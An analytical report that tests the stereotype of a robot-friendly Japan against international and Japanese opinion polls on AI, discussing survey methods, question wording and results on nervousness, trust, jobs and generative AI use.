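# What polls show about Japanese attitudes to AI, and whether they fit the robot-friendly stereotype

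## The robot-friendly stereotype and what a poll can test

The robot-friendly stereotype is the claim that, for cultural reasons, Japanese people are unusually fond of robots and therefore relaxed about artificial intelligence (AI). Japan's reputation for liking robots dates from the 1980s, and people who write about technology often infer the attitude to AI from it. The stereotype appears in headlines, roboticists' talks and academic work on religion and psychology. Surveys can test it because it is a claim about public opinion, and international surveys by the polling company Ipsos and the Pew Research Center in Washington now cover Japan. The stereotype's proponents don't all make the same claim, though, so a poll result that contradicts one version may not contradict another.

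### What the proponents argue

Schodt, a translator for industry, toured American plants around the end of 1984 and saw few industrial robots. His book *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988) grew out of wanting to know why Japan was finding automation so much easier. He thought the answer lay beyond the machines, so the book has chapters on fictional robots, toys and religion as well as manufacturing. The paperback's cover carried the question "Why are Japanese so comfortable around robots?", which assumes that they are. In a review of the book, the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested two reasons for this comfort. He wrote that Japan had skipped the terrible early stages of the industrial revolution, and that its main religions assign souls to living and non-living things alike, which spares people the frightening Western image of the soulless mechanism.

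Factory purchases are weak evidence of how the public feels about robots. In *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), the philosopher Kureha Makoto (呉羽, 2021) cites the suggestion that Japan was calm about the arrival of robots in the 1980s because lifetime employment kept workers from fearing for their jobs.

The religious argument has nonetheless become the best-known part of the stereotype. It rests on animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural objects and sometimes manufactured ones. In Japan, animism is closely tied to Shinto, the indigenous religion. Kitano's *'Rinri'* (2006) describes how the Japanese extended this belief from mountains and trees to everyday tools. Owners in pre-modern Japan often marked a tool with their name and the date of first use, when they believed it gained a spirit of its own. People still take worn-out tools to a temple or shrine for ritual burning,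 and some take their car to a shrine at New Year to pray against accidents. In December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine to pray for robot safety and the industry's success.

Kitano then adds a step that popular versions leave out. She reads *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, as the reasonable way to keep human relationships in order. A robot has no independent standing in this scheme. It gets its identity from its owner, and only while the owner uses it. This plausibly explains how someone might come to feel about a household robot after ten years, but it is much less obvious how it applies to software that screens job applications, which the applicant neither owns nor handles.

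Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, restates an argument he first published in 2006, which relies on the Shinto idea of *kami*, a sacred power that can reside in rocks, rivers, people and manufactured things. He notes that in the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests often performed rites when robots arrived in a factory, and workers brought the robots flowers. Some Japanese prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura built in 1928. Geraci is careful with the most famous quotation in this literature, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's remark that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, because Buddha-nature is in everything and so does not set robots apart. He concedes that few if any Japanese would call themselves Shintoists, but argues that people absorb religious ideas without recognising them as religious. That may well be right, but it makes his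 argument hard to disprove, because a survey that found little professed belief in Japan would not count against it.

Kaplan's *Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?* (2004) deals more with fear than with affection, comparing aspects of Japanese culture with Western myths and novels about artificial beings. He argued that Westerners understand themselves by analogy with machines, so every new machine that does something human unsettles their sense of what is special about people. In Japan, by contrast, "machines do not seem to affect human specificity" (quoted in Blair, *Why are humans scared of robots?*). Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues, in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, point out that Kaplan did not think the Japanese were necessarily more fascinated by such technology than Westerners. On their reading, he held that the West has a taboo on making artificial people and Japan has no strong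 one, so robots in Japan fall under the ordinary rules of conduct. If this explanation is right, Japanese respondents should be calm about robots, but not necessarily enthusiastic.

The other mechanism is fiction. Astro Boy (Atom in Japanese), the robot boy of Osamu Tezuka's comics, fights evil of his own will, attends school like other children and wins acceptance as a friend of humans. In 2003, the year of Atom's birth in the story, the Japanese research institute ATR wrote that, with this image in mind, most Japanese people have positive feelings toward humanoid robots. Tezuka himself credited Buddhism. In a remark that the MIT Media Lab reprints in *why westerners fear robots and the japanese do not*, he said that in Japan one finds "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance", which is weaker than love. Schodt observed in a 2011 preface that young people around the world now absorb Japanese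 ideas of what robots should be through comics and animation. If the comics make people feel positive about robots, they should now do so outside Japan too.

### A tradition with promoters

Much of this cultural material reached the public with official help. For *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (2014), Šabanović spent four months of 2005 as a visiting researcher at a robotics institute in Tsukuba and interviewed twenty-five researchers at sixteen other laboratories. She builds on earlier critics who argued that government, industry and academia worked to present robots as native to Japanese culture so that people would accept them.

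Šabanović opens with the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, the hub of the Japanese car industry. Over 22 million people visited, and they could watch around a hundred different robots clean, give directions, provide security and look after children. The economy ministry planned to make "partner robots" for the general public a key growth industry. Several *karakuri* dolls, mechanical figures from the Edo period (1600–1867), stood at the entrance to the robot pavilion as the ancestors of the machines inside. But the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity before the 1960s, when they resurfaced in response to the charge that Japan's technology depended on foreign innovations. In the 1930s, moreover, popular pictures had presented robots as a foreign menace. Šabanović calls this an "invented tradition", the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term for a recent practice that its promoters present as age-old.

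She found similar work inside the laboratories. Researchers in a publicly funded project taught the humanoid robot HRP-2 a folk dance, at a time when the government hoped that mixing culture with new technology would make the public more accepting of it. Each PARO, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal, comes with a birth certificate styled after a Japanese family register. HRP-2's designers considered modelling it on Astro Boy but decided against it, mainly for engineering reasons and partly because they feared complaints about putting a boy to work.

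A fair share of the testimony that Japan had a robot-friendly public came from people with a stake in there being one, though that doesn't make them insincere. The shrine visit Kitano cites was a company's public gesture, and the robot came out of a collaboration with the Waseda University laboratory of Takanishi Atsuo, who has himself argued that the Japanese treat everything as if it had a soul inside. Kitano was also at Waseda and mentions her own involvement in government robot projects.

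Šabanović interviewed the roboticists in English, and they knew she was comparing Japan with the United States, which may have encouraged them to talk about culture. She answers that they talked the same way in their publications and in daily laboratory life. The larger limitation for this report is that she studied roboticists, not the public. A recent, sponsored tradition can still take hold, and if decades of expos and cartoons made people comfortable with machines, that comfort would show up in polls however recent it was. Her history is evidence against ancient religion as the explanation, but it doesn't show how worried people are now.

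### Four claims that data could contradict

In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) extend the argument from robots to algorithms and AI, and from Japan to Asia generally, though they acknowledge that cross-cultural studies of the question conflict. The stereotype holds in full only if four things are true.

- The Japanese worry less about AI than other publics do. Levels of worry like those in other rich countries would contradict this.
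- They are keener on AI. Low excitement, or low expectations of benefit, would contradict this.
- They differ from neighbouring Asian publics as well as from Western ones. If South Koreans, say, gave much the same answers, Japan would need no special explanation.
- The cause is their attitude to robots. If Japanese people who like robots were no more relaxed about AI than Japanese people who do not, this would be in trouble even if everything else held.

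Proponents of the stereotype differ on whether it sets Japan apart from its neighbours. Kitano draws on Shinto, which is Japanese, and contrasts Japan with the West. Kureha notes that the anthropologist Okuno Takuji, who coined "techno-animism" in 1983 for the habit of treating machines as if they were alive, draws on Buddhism and contrasts East Asia with Western Europe. Yam and colleagues also refer to the East as a whole. Japan should differ from South Korea and China if Shinto is the explanation, but not necessarily if Buddhism is.

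The claim about causes is the hardest to test with the usual kind of poll. National averages can show that Japanese attitudes are unusual, but Japan's age structure, economic history or other distinctive features might explain the result. Evidence on causes has to come from data linking each person's view of robots to their view of AI, or from experiments on attitudes to robots.

The attitudes involved also differ in kind. Liking robots is a feeling about physical machines, often cute ones. Welcoming AI products is closer to a consumer's judgement about whether a translation app or diagnostic tool makes life better and whether the company behind it can be trusted. Being unafraid of advanced AI is a forecast about what much more capable systems will do to jobs, politics or human control. Someone can love a robot seal, refuse to let software read a medical scan, and give no thought to the long-term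 future.

Kureha also distinguishes seeing a soul in a thing from being friendly to it. Someone who hits a faulty television, for example, treats it as a living thing while being violent to it. In Japanese folklore, tools that acquire spirits in old age sometimes curse people. So even solid evidence of animism would not show that people feel affection for robots, and people who do feel affection for them may still worry about AI.

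The strongest counterargument concerns the meaning of the word "robot". Blair reports that Nomura, who studies attitudes to robots at Ryukoku University, does not think a robot needs a body and would include computer graphics. If ordinary Japanese usage is that broad, feelings about robots could carry over to software more easily than an English speaker would assume.

### What a survey number can bear

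A random sample gives every member of a population a known chance of selection, for instance by dialling random telephone numbers. An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer web surveys, from which the pollster picks a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Panel members are all online and willing to answer surveys, so they are probably more at ease with technology than other people. In a rich country this bias is likely to be modest, except among the very old, whom panels reach poorly. In poorer countries panels overrepresent urban and educated people, so comparing a Japanese panel with an Indian one means comparing roughly the general public in Japan with a more elite group in India.

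For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, this is about 3 percentage points either way. The margin for a difference between two such polls, whether from two countries or two years, is about 4.4 points, because both figures can be off. Strictly speaking, the formula does not apply to online panels. Pollsters often quote a similar margin for them, but it leaves out the error that comes from who signs up, which a bigger sample does not remove.

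The way a poll is conducted also affects the answers. Some people adjust their answers to seem respectable when a live interviewer is listening on the telephone. Web polls have no interviewer, and they may also display a "not sure" option. A difference between a telephone poll and a web poll is therefore not good evidence of a difference in opinion.

Question format deserves the most attention because Ipsos and Pew use different ones. Ipsos asks whether people agree with statements. Nervousness is the share who agree that products and services using AI make them nervous, and excitement is the share who agree that such products and services make them excited. A person can agree with both statements or with neither. Net excitement is excitement minus nervousness, in percentage points, and has a larger margin of error than either share. For 1,000 people split evenly on both statements, the margin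 is about 4 points if the two answers are unrelated and about 6 if they are exact opposites. Pew's 2025 survey asked people to choose whether more AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Concern is the share who chose "more concerned than excited".

These measures can differ without contradicting each other. Someone who is slightly uneasy about AI and not at all excited by it may well not agree that AI makes them nervous, but if asked to weigh the two feelings, they would have to say they are more concerned than excited. A country of such people would appear relaxed in Ipsos's results and worried in Pew's.

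Translation adds a further difficulty. Syrdal and colleagues discuss a widely used scale of negative attitudes towards robots, which was developed from Japanese responses, and warn that even a faithful translation may depend on ideas that people in other cultures do not share. The same problem could arise when "nervous" or "excited" is translated into Japanese. Populations also differ in how they use response options. Survey researchers use the term "answering style" for a habit of agreeing, disagreeing or choosing the middle option regardless of the question.

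## The case that Japan is unusually unworried

In an Ipsos poll from spring 2026, 31% of Japanese respondents agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous, and 55% disagreed. The average across 32 countries was 50% agreement. The figure was 64% in the United States and 40% in both South Korea and China. Only Israel's was lower than Japan's, at 30%, and a one-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

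### Four years of low nervousness

The figures come from the Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly web survey that began in 2022. Its statements cover how people feel about AI, how well they think they understand it, and whether they trust the companies that use it. For the 2026 wave, Ipsos questioned 23,532 adults under 75 between 20 March and 3 April. The age limit excludes more people in Japan than in most countries because so many Japanese are 75 or older.

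Japan's figure was also low in earlier years. Ipsos (2024) found that 23% of Japanese respondents were nervous about AI in 2023 and 25% in 2024, and Ipsos (2025) found that 29% were in 2025. Japan had the lowest figure of any country surveyed in 2024, 9 points below China, and again in 2025, 11 points below South Korea and Poland. Israel wasn't surveyed in either of those years, so its lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that Japan's position relative to Israel has changed.

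Japan's 23% in 2023 is the most striking figure in the series because Ipsos collected it just after the biggest jump in worry that the AI Monitor has recorded. Average nervousness across countries was 39% in 2022, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. ChatGPT came out late that year, and by mid-2023 the average was 52%. Ipsos recorded an increase in every country it had tracked between the two waves.

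Japanese nervousness has since risen by 8 points in three years, while the average has stayed between 50% and 53%. The gap has narrowed from 29 points to 19. With 1,000 respondents in each wave, the margin of error on that rise would be about 4 points, so the rise is probably real. The case for an unworried Japan is therefore getting weaker. If nervousness kept rising at the same pace, Japan would reach today's average in about seven years.

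The rise seems to have come from people who were undecided rather than from people who used to say they weren't nervous. In 2024, 54% of Japanese respondents disagreed with the statement, and 21% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest such share in any of the 32 countries. By 2026 the undecided share had fallen to 14%, while 55% disagreed. Ipsos doesn't survey the same people each year, so these figures show only the net change.

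The same numbers also weaken the case. In 2024, 59% of Chinese respondents and 55% of South Koreans disagreed with the statement about being nervous, slightly more than in Japan. Japan stands out for how few people agree, but Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) notes that Japan has some of the lowest agreement rates across the Ipsos statements generally, which could reflect answering style.

Excluding everyone who took no side gives a partial check on this result. In the 2025 wave, 35% of the Japanese who took a side said that AI products made them nervous, compared with 42% in South Korea, the next lowest country, and an average of about 58%. Japan still ranks lowest, but its gap with the next country shrinks from 11 points to 7. Neutral answers alone therefore can't explain the result, though this check doesn't correct for people who disagree out of habit.

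Low nervousness is not typical of Asia either. Ipsos (2026) puts nervousness at 63% in India, 61% in Thailand, 58% in Singapore and 53% in Malaysia, and describes Japan as "different again".

### Robots and AI before ChatGPT

An older survey, which did not ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, found a similar pattern. Between October 2019 and March 2020, Pew polled representative samples of adults in 20 places, using telephone interviews in Japan. It described AI as computer systems designed to imitate human behaviour and asked whether, considering all the advantages and disadvantages, the development of AI had mostly been good or bad for society. *Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics* (Funk, Tyson and colleagues, 2020) reports that 65% in Japan said good and 18% said bad, compared with medians of 53% and 33% across the 20 places.

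Japanese men were much more positive about AI than Japanese women (73% to 56%), but even the women's figure was above the median for all adults across the 20 publics. Four publics, all Asian, were more positive overall than Japan, led by Singapore at 72%. Only Singaporeans and Indians were less likely than the Japanese to call AI a bad thing.

Pew asked the same question about "using robots to automate many jobs humans have done in the past". That wording is fairly unflattering to robots because it reminds people of the jobs. Even so, 68% of Japanese respondents said this automation had been a good thing, the highest share among the 20 publics, and 17% said it had been bad, the lowest. The medians were 48% good and 42% bad, and in the United States more people said bad than good. Even among Japanese people without a postsecondary education, 64% called job automation good, a larger share than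 in the whole population of any other public except Sweden.

This is about the strongest polling support there is for the robot-friendly stereotype, with two reservations. First, 66% of Swedes also called job automation good, a result within the margin of error of Japan's, and their view presumably didn't come from Shinto or Astro Boy. Second, Japan came top on robots but only fifth on AI, so whatever was special about its view of robots didn't fully extend to software. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* points to a more ordinary explanation than religion, namely that Japan has long been a leader in making robots, and they increasingly help people there with things like household chores and the care of the elderly.

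Other answers from the same survey count against the possibility that people with no strong opinion gave positive answers out of politeness to a live interviewer. Among Japanese respondents, 68% opposed expanding nuclear power, 61% rated the risk of side effects from childhood vaccines as medium or high, and only 14% said that genetically modified food was generally safe to eat. Nuclear power is a special case after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but vaccines and food aren't. These answers suggest that Japanese respondents were quite willing to be negative about a technology on the telephone, yet they were much less negative about AI and robots.

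The survey's age is a bigger limitation. Hardly anyone had talked to a capable chatbot in early 2020, so respondents had a vaguer idea of what they were judging than they would in 2026.

### A smaller gap in Pew's 2025 survey

Pew asked about AI again between January and April 2025, once more by telephone in Japan. This time it asked people to weigh their concern against their excitement. In Japan, 28% were more concerned than excited, 55% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives medians of 34%, 42% and 16% respectively for the 25 countries surveyed.

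Japan is relatively unworried here, but it is no longer an outlier. Concern was lower in South Korea (16%), India, Israel, Nigeria and Turkey, and Germany was practically level with Japan at 29%. However, between 16% and 26% of people in India, Israel, Nigeria and Turkey gave no answer, compared with 1% in Japan, which lowers every other share in those four countries. Among people who did answer, Nigerians and Turks were more concerned than the Japanese, leaving three countries below Japan. Even so, Japan stands out much less than it did in the Ipsos survey that same spring, where it ranked lowest of 30 countries.

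| Country | Nervousness, Ipsos 2025 | Concern, Pew 2025 | Equally concerned and excited, Pew 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 29% | 28% | 55% |
| South Korea | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| Italy | 44% | 50% | 37% |
| Germany | 46% | 29% | 53% |
| Sweden | 55% | 31% | 45% |
| United States | 64% | 50% | 38% |

Germany and Japan are 17 points apart in the Ipsos figures and 1 point apart in Pew's. For Sweden and Japan, the gap falls from 26 points to 3. The wording of the questions explains this better than the change from web to telephone. The change may have had some effect, but it should largely cancel out, because Ipsos surveyed all three countries on the web and Pew surveyed all three by telephone.

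Pew's question compares people's concern about AI with their excitement, so it doesn't measure how strong either feeling is. Someone who would rate both feelings at 8 out of 10 and someone who would rate both at 1 have to give the same answer, "equally concerned and excited", because Pew offers no option for feeling neither. Ipsos's results count the first person as nervous but not the second. A public with many people of the second kind will look unusually calm on Ipsos's nervousness question, but on Pew's those people will fall into the middle category. Japan seems to be such a public. In 2025 Ipsos described it as "a bit of an outlier: neither excited nor nervous". South Koreans, who are far more excited about AI than the Japanese, look more positive on Pew's question even though more of them told Ipsos they were nervous.

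The polling therefore supports the claim that the Japanese worry less strongly about AI than people elsewhere, but not that they feel good about it on balance. More of them were mainly concerned than mainly excited, as in every other country surveyed except South Korea and Israel.

Lack of exposure to AI doesn't seem to explain the calm. In the same survey, 53% of the Japanese said they had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share of the 25 countries, though France and Germany were within two points. The share was 77% among Japanese adults under 35 and 39% among those aged 50 and over. Americans had heard about as much (47%) but were far more concerned, so exposure to the subject doesn't produce worry at the same rate everywhere. Lack of understanding could still be a factor, since only 41% of the Japanese told Ipsos in 2025 that they had a good understanding of what AI is, the lowest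 share of 30 countries.

Age makes Japan's result more surprising. Older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI in 18 of Pew's 25 countries. Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world, which, all else being equal, should have raised its share of mainly concerned adults. Ipsos, however, found that the mix of excitement and nervousness in each country did not mostly follow the median age of its population.

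Trust in government regulation evidently doesn't explain why the Japanese are calm about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), 41% had at least some trust in Japan to regulate AI effectively, 39% had little or none, and 21% weren't sure. Across the countries surveyed, the median figures for trust in one's own country were 55%, 32% and 12%, and only Greece, Argentina, Brazil and Italy had less trust than Japan. Few Japanese held strong views, with 7% trusting Japan a lot and 7% not at all. In Greece, where trust was lowest, 33% had no trust at all.

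Japanese respondents were as likely to trust the United States to regulate AI as they were to trust Japan, at 41% each. For the European Union, 43% trusted it and 37% were unsure, the largest unsure share in any country. Only 7% trusted China, the lowest figure among the 25 publics surveyed. Japanese respondents appear to doubt the regulators without being especially alarmed about AI.

### Young people and the dangers of AI

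The consultancy GlobeScan came closer to asking about danger itself than the surveys above, which concern products, daily life and society. In July and August 2025, it asked 31,960 people online in 33 markets how serious they considered a series of possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence". GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, published in May 2026, gives the results for Generation Z, roughly the people born between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Among young Japanese, 12% called those dangers "very serious", the lowest share listed, tied with Thailand. The share was 13% in China and Italy, 21% in South Korea, and 40% in the United States and India, the highest listed.

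This is useful support, since a different pollster asked a different question and found Japan in the same place. The order at the bottom of the list is uncertain, because GlobeScan averaged about 970 respondents per market and Generation Z is only a fraction of them. If 150 of the Japanese respondents belonged to it, the margin of error would be around 5 points either way. That is large enough to change Japan's order relative to China, Italy and the Netherlands (16%), but far too small to explain a 28-point gap with the United States.

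Thailand's results are another reason for caution. Its young people tie with Japan's for the least alarm about AI's dangers, yet 61% of Thai adults told Ipsos in 2026 that AI products make them nervous. Either young Thais differ greatly from their elders or the two questions measure different things. GlobeScan also reported only the top answer of four, so the 12% excludes young people in Japan who think the dangers are "somewhat serious". If Japanese respondents tend to avoid the strongest option on a scale, the figure will understate how many see a problem.

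None of these surveys asked Japanese people whether AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Such a poll may exist, but the results above can't replace it. GlobeScan let respondents decide what "dangers" meant, so a 20-year-old might have been thinking of fake videos, cheating at university or the job market. Ipsos asked about products and services, which encourages people to picture a phone or a shopping site rather than a much more powerful system.

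## The case that Japan is sceptical of AI

In March 2026 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a private foundation in Tokyo, published *AI Pessimism in Japan*, an article that called Japanese opinion on AI "strikingly pessimistic". It relies mainly on the 2024 wave of the Ipsos AI Monitor, which Stanford republished in its AI Index for 2025. Two charts compare countries by the share of people who agreed with selected statements about AI and the share who expected AI to improve particular parts of their lives and of society over the next three to five years. The Japanese answers resembled those of several Western countries and were much less hopeful than China's.

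In the same wave, Japan had the lowest nervousness of all 32 countries, which the article doesn't discuss. Both findings count how many people agree with a statement, so a public that seldom agrees will look pessimistic when the statements are hopeful and calm when the statement is about being nervous.

### Modest hopes and low trust

By 2026 Japan no longer looked much less excited about AI than average. Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) puts excitement there at 47%, compared with an average of 51%.

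| | Excitement | Nervousness | Net excitement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 74% | 40% | +34 |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | +16 |
| Average of 32 countries | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% | −25 |
| United States | 33% | 64% | −31 |
| Australia | 36% | 67% | −31 |

Japan's net excitement about AI is well above average because so few people are nervous, so "pessimism" is a poor word for Japanese attitudes. The comparison that supports the sceptical case is with South Korea, a neighbour with similar technology and only slightly more nervousness, but far more enthusiasm. Half of Japanese respondents said that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with an average of 55%.

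Japanese people seem less hopeful when asked what AI will do. 20% expected it to improve their health, 9% expected it to make their health worse, and 60% expected no change. 24% expected AI to improve the economy and 18% expected it to do harm. In China, 77% thought more use of AI would improve the economy. Australians and New Zealanders were gloomier than the Japanese, with more of them expecting economic harm than benefit.

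So a large part of the Japanese public seems to doubt that AI will make much difference either way. In the 2025 wave, by contrast, more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore said AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years, according to Stanford HAI. People who expect little from a technology have less reason to be excited by it or to fear it.

Trust is the strongest part of the sceptical case. In 2026, only 30% of Japanese respondents trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, against an average of 47%. That 17-point gap is much wider than the gaps on excitement (4 points) and benefits (5 points). A general reluctance to agree with statements would presumably lower all three by similar amounts, so the wider gap on trust probably reflects some real distrust.

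This scepticism doesn't seem to be distrust of machines, however. In the same survey, 42% trusted AI not to discriminate against people, while only 28% trusted other people not to.

Some evidence suggests that trust is growing. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) used daily tracking by the polling company Morning Consult, which asks whether people trust individual AI brands "to do the right thing". Trust in these brands rose in Japan in the year to April 2026, while the shares of people using ChatGPT and Gemini each grew by 15.5 percentage points. This is consistent with the Ipsos findings, because people can come to trust a product they use every day and still doubt that companies in general protect personal data.

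### Five ways to ask about jobs

Pessimists clearly outnumber optimists on the question of work. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 31% of Japanese respondents expected AI to make the job market worse and 17% expected it to make it better. Among those with a job, 36% thought AI was likely to replace it within five years, practically the same as the average of 35%. Yet the Japanese are much less likely than people elsewhere to say that AI makes them nervous.

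Polls run inside Japan also find plenty of concern about jobs, but how much depends heavily on the question. Inoue Atsushi (井上, 2023), in *技術革新と政策需要との関連性* ("The Relationship between Technological Innovation and Policy Demand"), analysed a March 2023 survey by the think tank NIRA. NIRA drew 2,000 people from an online panel, and 1,805 of them passed a check for careless answering. Inoue weighted their answers to match the population by age, sex, region, employment and voting. In the weighted results, 46% thought that "digitalisation and technological innovation" were likely to eliminate their own job or a family member's. Only 30% thought new work they would like to try was likely to appear, and 37% expected neither.

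Inoue calls the 46% "technological unemployment anxiety", but the question was about what people thought likely, not how they felt about it, and it didn't mention AI. Still, the people who expected job losses were more inclined to support income redistribution and to hold populist views, which suggests their answers reflected a real concern. They had probably heard more about jobs being lost than about jobs being created. In a rough count of articles in the newspaper Nikkei since 2010, Inoue found 88 that mentioned AI together with taking jobs and four that mentioned it with creating them.

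Nearly half of Japanese respondents were worried about machines and AI taking over jobs that humans do, according to *How People Deal with the Advancement of Digitalization* (Kobayashi and Murata, 2025). The paper reports Japanese results from the International Social Survey Programme, a network of institutes that run surveys on shared topics. Kobayashi and Murata work for the public broadcaster NHK, the network's Japanese member. The survey includes people whom an online panel cannot reach, since 15% of respondents don't use the internet at all.

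Two public bodies also asked about jobs. The communications ministry surveys people about AI for its annual white paper, and *個人におけるAI利用* (総務省, 2026) ("AI Use by Individuals") gives results for fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government polled 10,082 residents aged 15 and over between November 2025 and January 2026, 94% of them online and the rest by post or in person. The results are in *都民の AI に関する意識調査* (東京都, 2026) ("Survey of Tokyo Residents' Attitudes to AI").

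| Survey | What respondents thought or felt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inoue, March 2023 | New technology is likely to eliminate my job or a family member's | 46% |
| Kobayashi and Murata, published 2025 | Worried about machines and AI taking over human jobs | Nearly half |
| Communications ministry, fiscal 2025 | AI will replace my work and I will lose my job | 40% |
| Ipsos, spring 2026 | AI is likely to replace my job within five years (workers only) | 36% |
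| Tokyo government, winter 2025–26 | AI will reduce employment and jobs will disappear (picked from a list) | 13% |

Tokyo's labour market may explain a little of the drop to 13%, but the format of the question probably explains most of it. The Tokyo government showed people eight possible effects of AI, plus an option for no particular effect, and let them tick as many as they liked. People can easily leave a box empty even if they would agree with the statement when asked about it directly. The ministry asked people to rate the statement on its own, with four answers and no middle option, so anyone undecided had to lean one way. Only 12% fully agreed that they would lose their job, while the other 28% chose the weaker answer, that they agreed if they had to say.

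### Worry about named risks

The ministry's respondents were more worried about fakes than about their jobs. The ministry asked how far they saw each of eleven possible consequences of AI as a risk, and the top answer, at 75%, was mistaking a realistic fake video, voice or image for the real thing. When Tokyo residents ticked effects from a list, only 30% picked the spread of false information. The figure was 48% among those aged 70 and over and 20% among those in their 30s.

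Many people also express concern about privacy and accuracy when asked about them specifically. In Kobayashi and Murata's survey, 70% felt uneasy about not being able to check whether information from AI is accurate. In Tokyo, 66% were at least somewhat reluctant to have their personal data and records of their behaviour used to train AI, and 73% thought AI-generated content needed a label.

These results are compatible with the low nervousness that Ipsos finds. Ipsos asks people how they feel about AI products in general, and respondents have to think of any dangers themselves. The ministry names a danger and asks people to judge it. Most people will agree that a convincing fake video is a risk once someone describes it to them, even if they hadn't been worried about it before. Wanting labels isn't necessarily a sign of worry either, because someone can like AI images and still want to know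 which images they are.

People can expect AI to bring new risks without thinking that it is bad on balance. In December 2024, Tanibe Tetsushi (谷辺, 2026) surveyed 1,000 members of an online panel, aged 20 to 69, for *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* ("A Survey of Risk Perceptions in the Development and Use of AI"). When asked to weigh the good and bad sides of AI's development, 46% saw more good and 16% saw more bad. AI ranked above nuclear power, genetically modified crops and cultured meat, and below only space exploration. But 66% expected the spread of AI to create risks that nobody had anticipated. At least 49% of the sample must therefore have expected unforeseen risks without thinking that AI was bad on balance.

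Unforeseen risks drew more agreement than any specific risk Tanibe listed, including unemployment, excessive trust in AI and the decline of human intellectual abilities. People who knew more about science, or followed it more closely, were somewhat more likely to expect unforeseen risks. That counts against the idea that Japanese worry about AI comes mostly from ignorance, though all the factors in Tanibe's analysis together explained only 11% of the variation between people. Tanibe also warns that online panels tend to over-represent people at ease with technology, so public opinion could be less favourable to AI than the survey suggests.

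The Tokyo government came closer than the other pollsters to asking about loss of control. It asked what AI is compared with humans and allowed one answer. Half chose "a tool that supports human work", 28% had no particular view, and 7.5% chose an autonomous entity that humans cannot control. That is a small minority, but a person who regards AI as a tool today and fears what it may become would probably have chosen "tool".

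The Tokyo figures may be less reliable than the huge sample suggests. Among the 470 teenagers, 22% said they had never heard of AI and 17% said they hardly ever used the internet. Neither figure is believable, and some of the teenagers presumably clicked through without reading the questions. Such careless answers would inflate the share with no view and could equally hide worry or enthusiasm.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation writes that around 70% of Japan's population wants stricter rules on AI development. Its source is a poll that the news agency Kyodo published in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Nearly 70% of respondents wanted regulation of the development of AI chatbots. The poll is reasonable evidence that the Japanese were not indifferent to the technology, but it is too old to show what they want in 2026. People who support rules for a technology may also still expect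 it to do more good than harm.

### Do the domestic polls show that Japan is different?

These polls mostly can't show whether Japan is more sceptical than other countries. If 70% of Japanese people are uneasy about information they cannot check, we can't tell whether that is unusual unless people elsewhere are asked the same question. The figure might be 60% or 85% in France. The same goes for Inoue's 46% and Tanibe's 66%. The International Social Survey Programme may eventually help, since its members run surveys on the same theme in many countries, but Kobayashi and Murata deal only with Japan.

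The communications ministry is the exception, because it also surveyed people in the United States, Germany and China. About 69% of Americans, 68% of Germans and 62% of Chinese respondents saw mistaking fakes for reality as a risk, compared with 75% of Japanese respondents. The differences are modest. But Americans were more than twice as likely as the Japanese to tell Ipsos that AI makes them nervous, whereas on the ministry's question the Japanese were slightly more likely than Americans to see a risk. Japan's reputation for calm evidently depends on pollsters asking about feelings towards AI in general.

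The share of Japanese respondents who saw a risk also rose between fiscal 2024 and 2025 for every item the ministry asked about in both years, while "don't know" answers fell from about 21% to about 12%. As with the rise in nervousness since 2024, the increase seems to have come from people who previously had no view. Part of it may also come from the 15- to 19-year-olds the ministry added to its sample in fiscal 2025.

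### How many people use AI

The same change affects the ministry's best-known figures. The share of Japanese respondents who had ever used generative AI was 9.1% in fiscal 2023, 26.7% in fiscal 2024 and 58.8% in fiscal 2025. Without the teenagers, the fiscal 2025 figure is 52.2%, still almost double the year before. Japan remains behind the United States and Germany (both 75.6%) and China (93.6%).

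A few months later, a poll by the news agency Jiji found far fewer users. In Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026), 30.8% said they use generative AI and 67.8% said they don't. Jiji tried to interview 2,000 adults across the country over four days in June 2026, and 57.1%, or about 1,140 people, gave valid answers.

| Age | Have ever used it, ministry | Use it, Jiji |
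|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 91.7% | not reported separately |
| 20–29 (Jiji: 18–29) | 78.2% | 53.3% |
| 30–39 | 56.3% | 56.2% |
| 40–49 | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| 50–59 | 44.2% | 27.4% |
| 60–69 | 33.5% | 21.9% |

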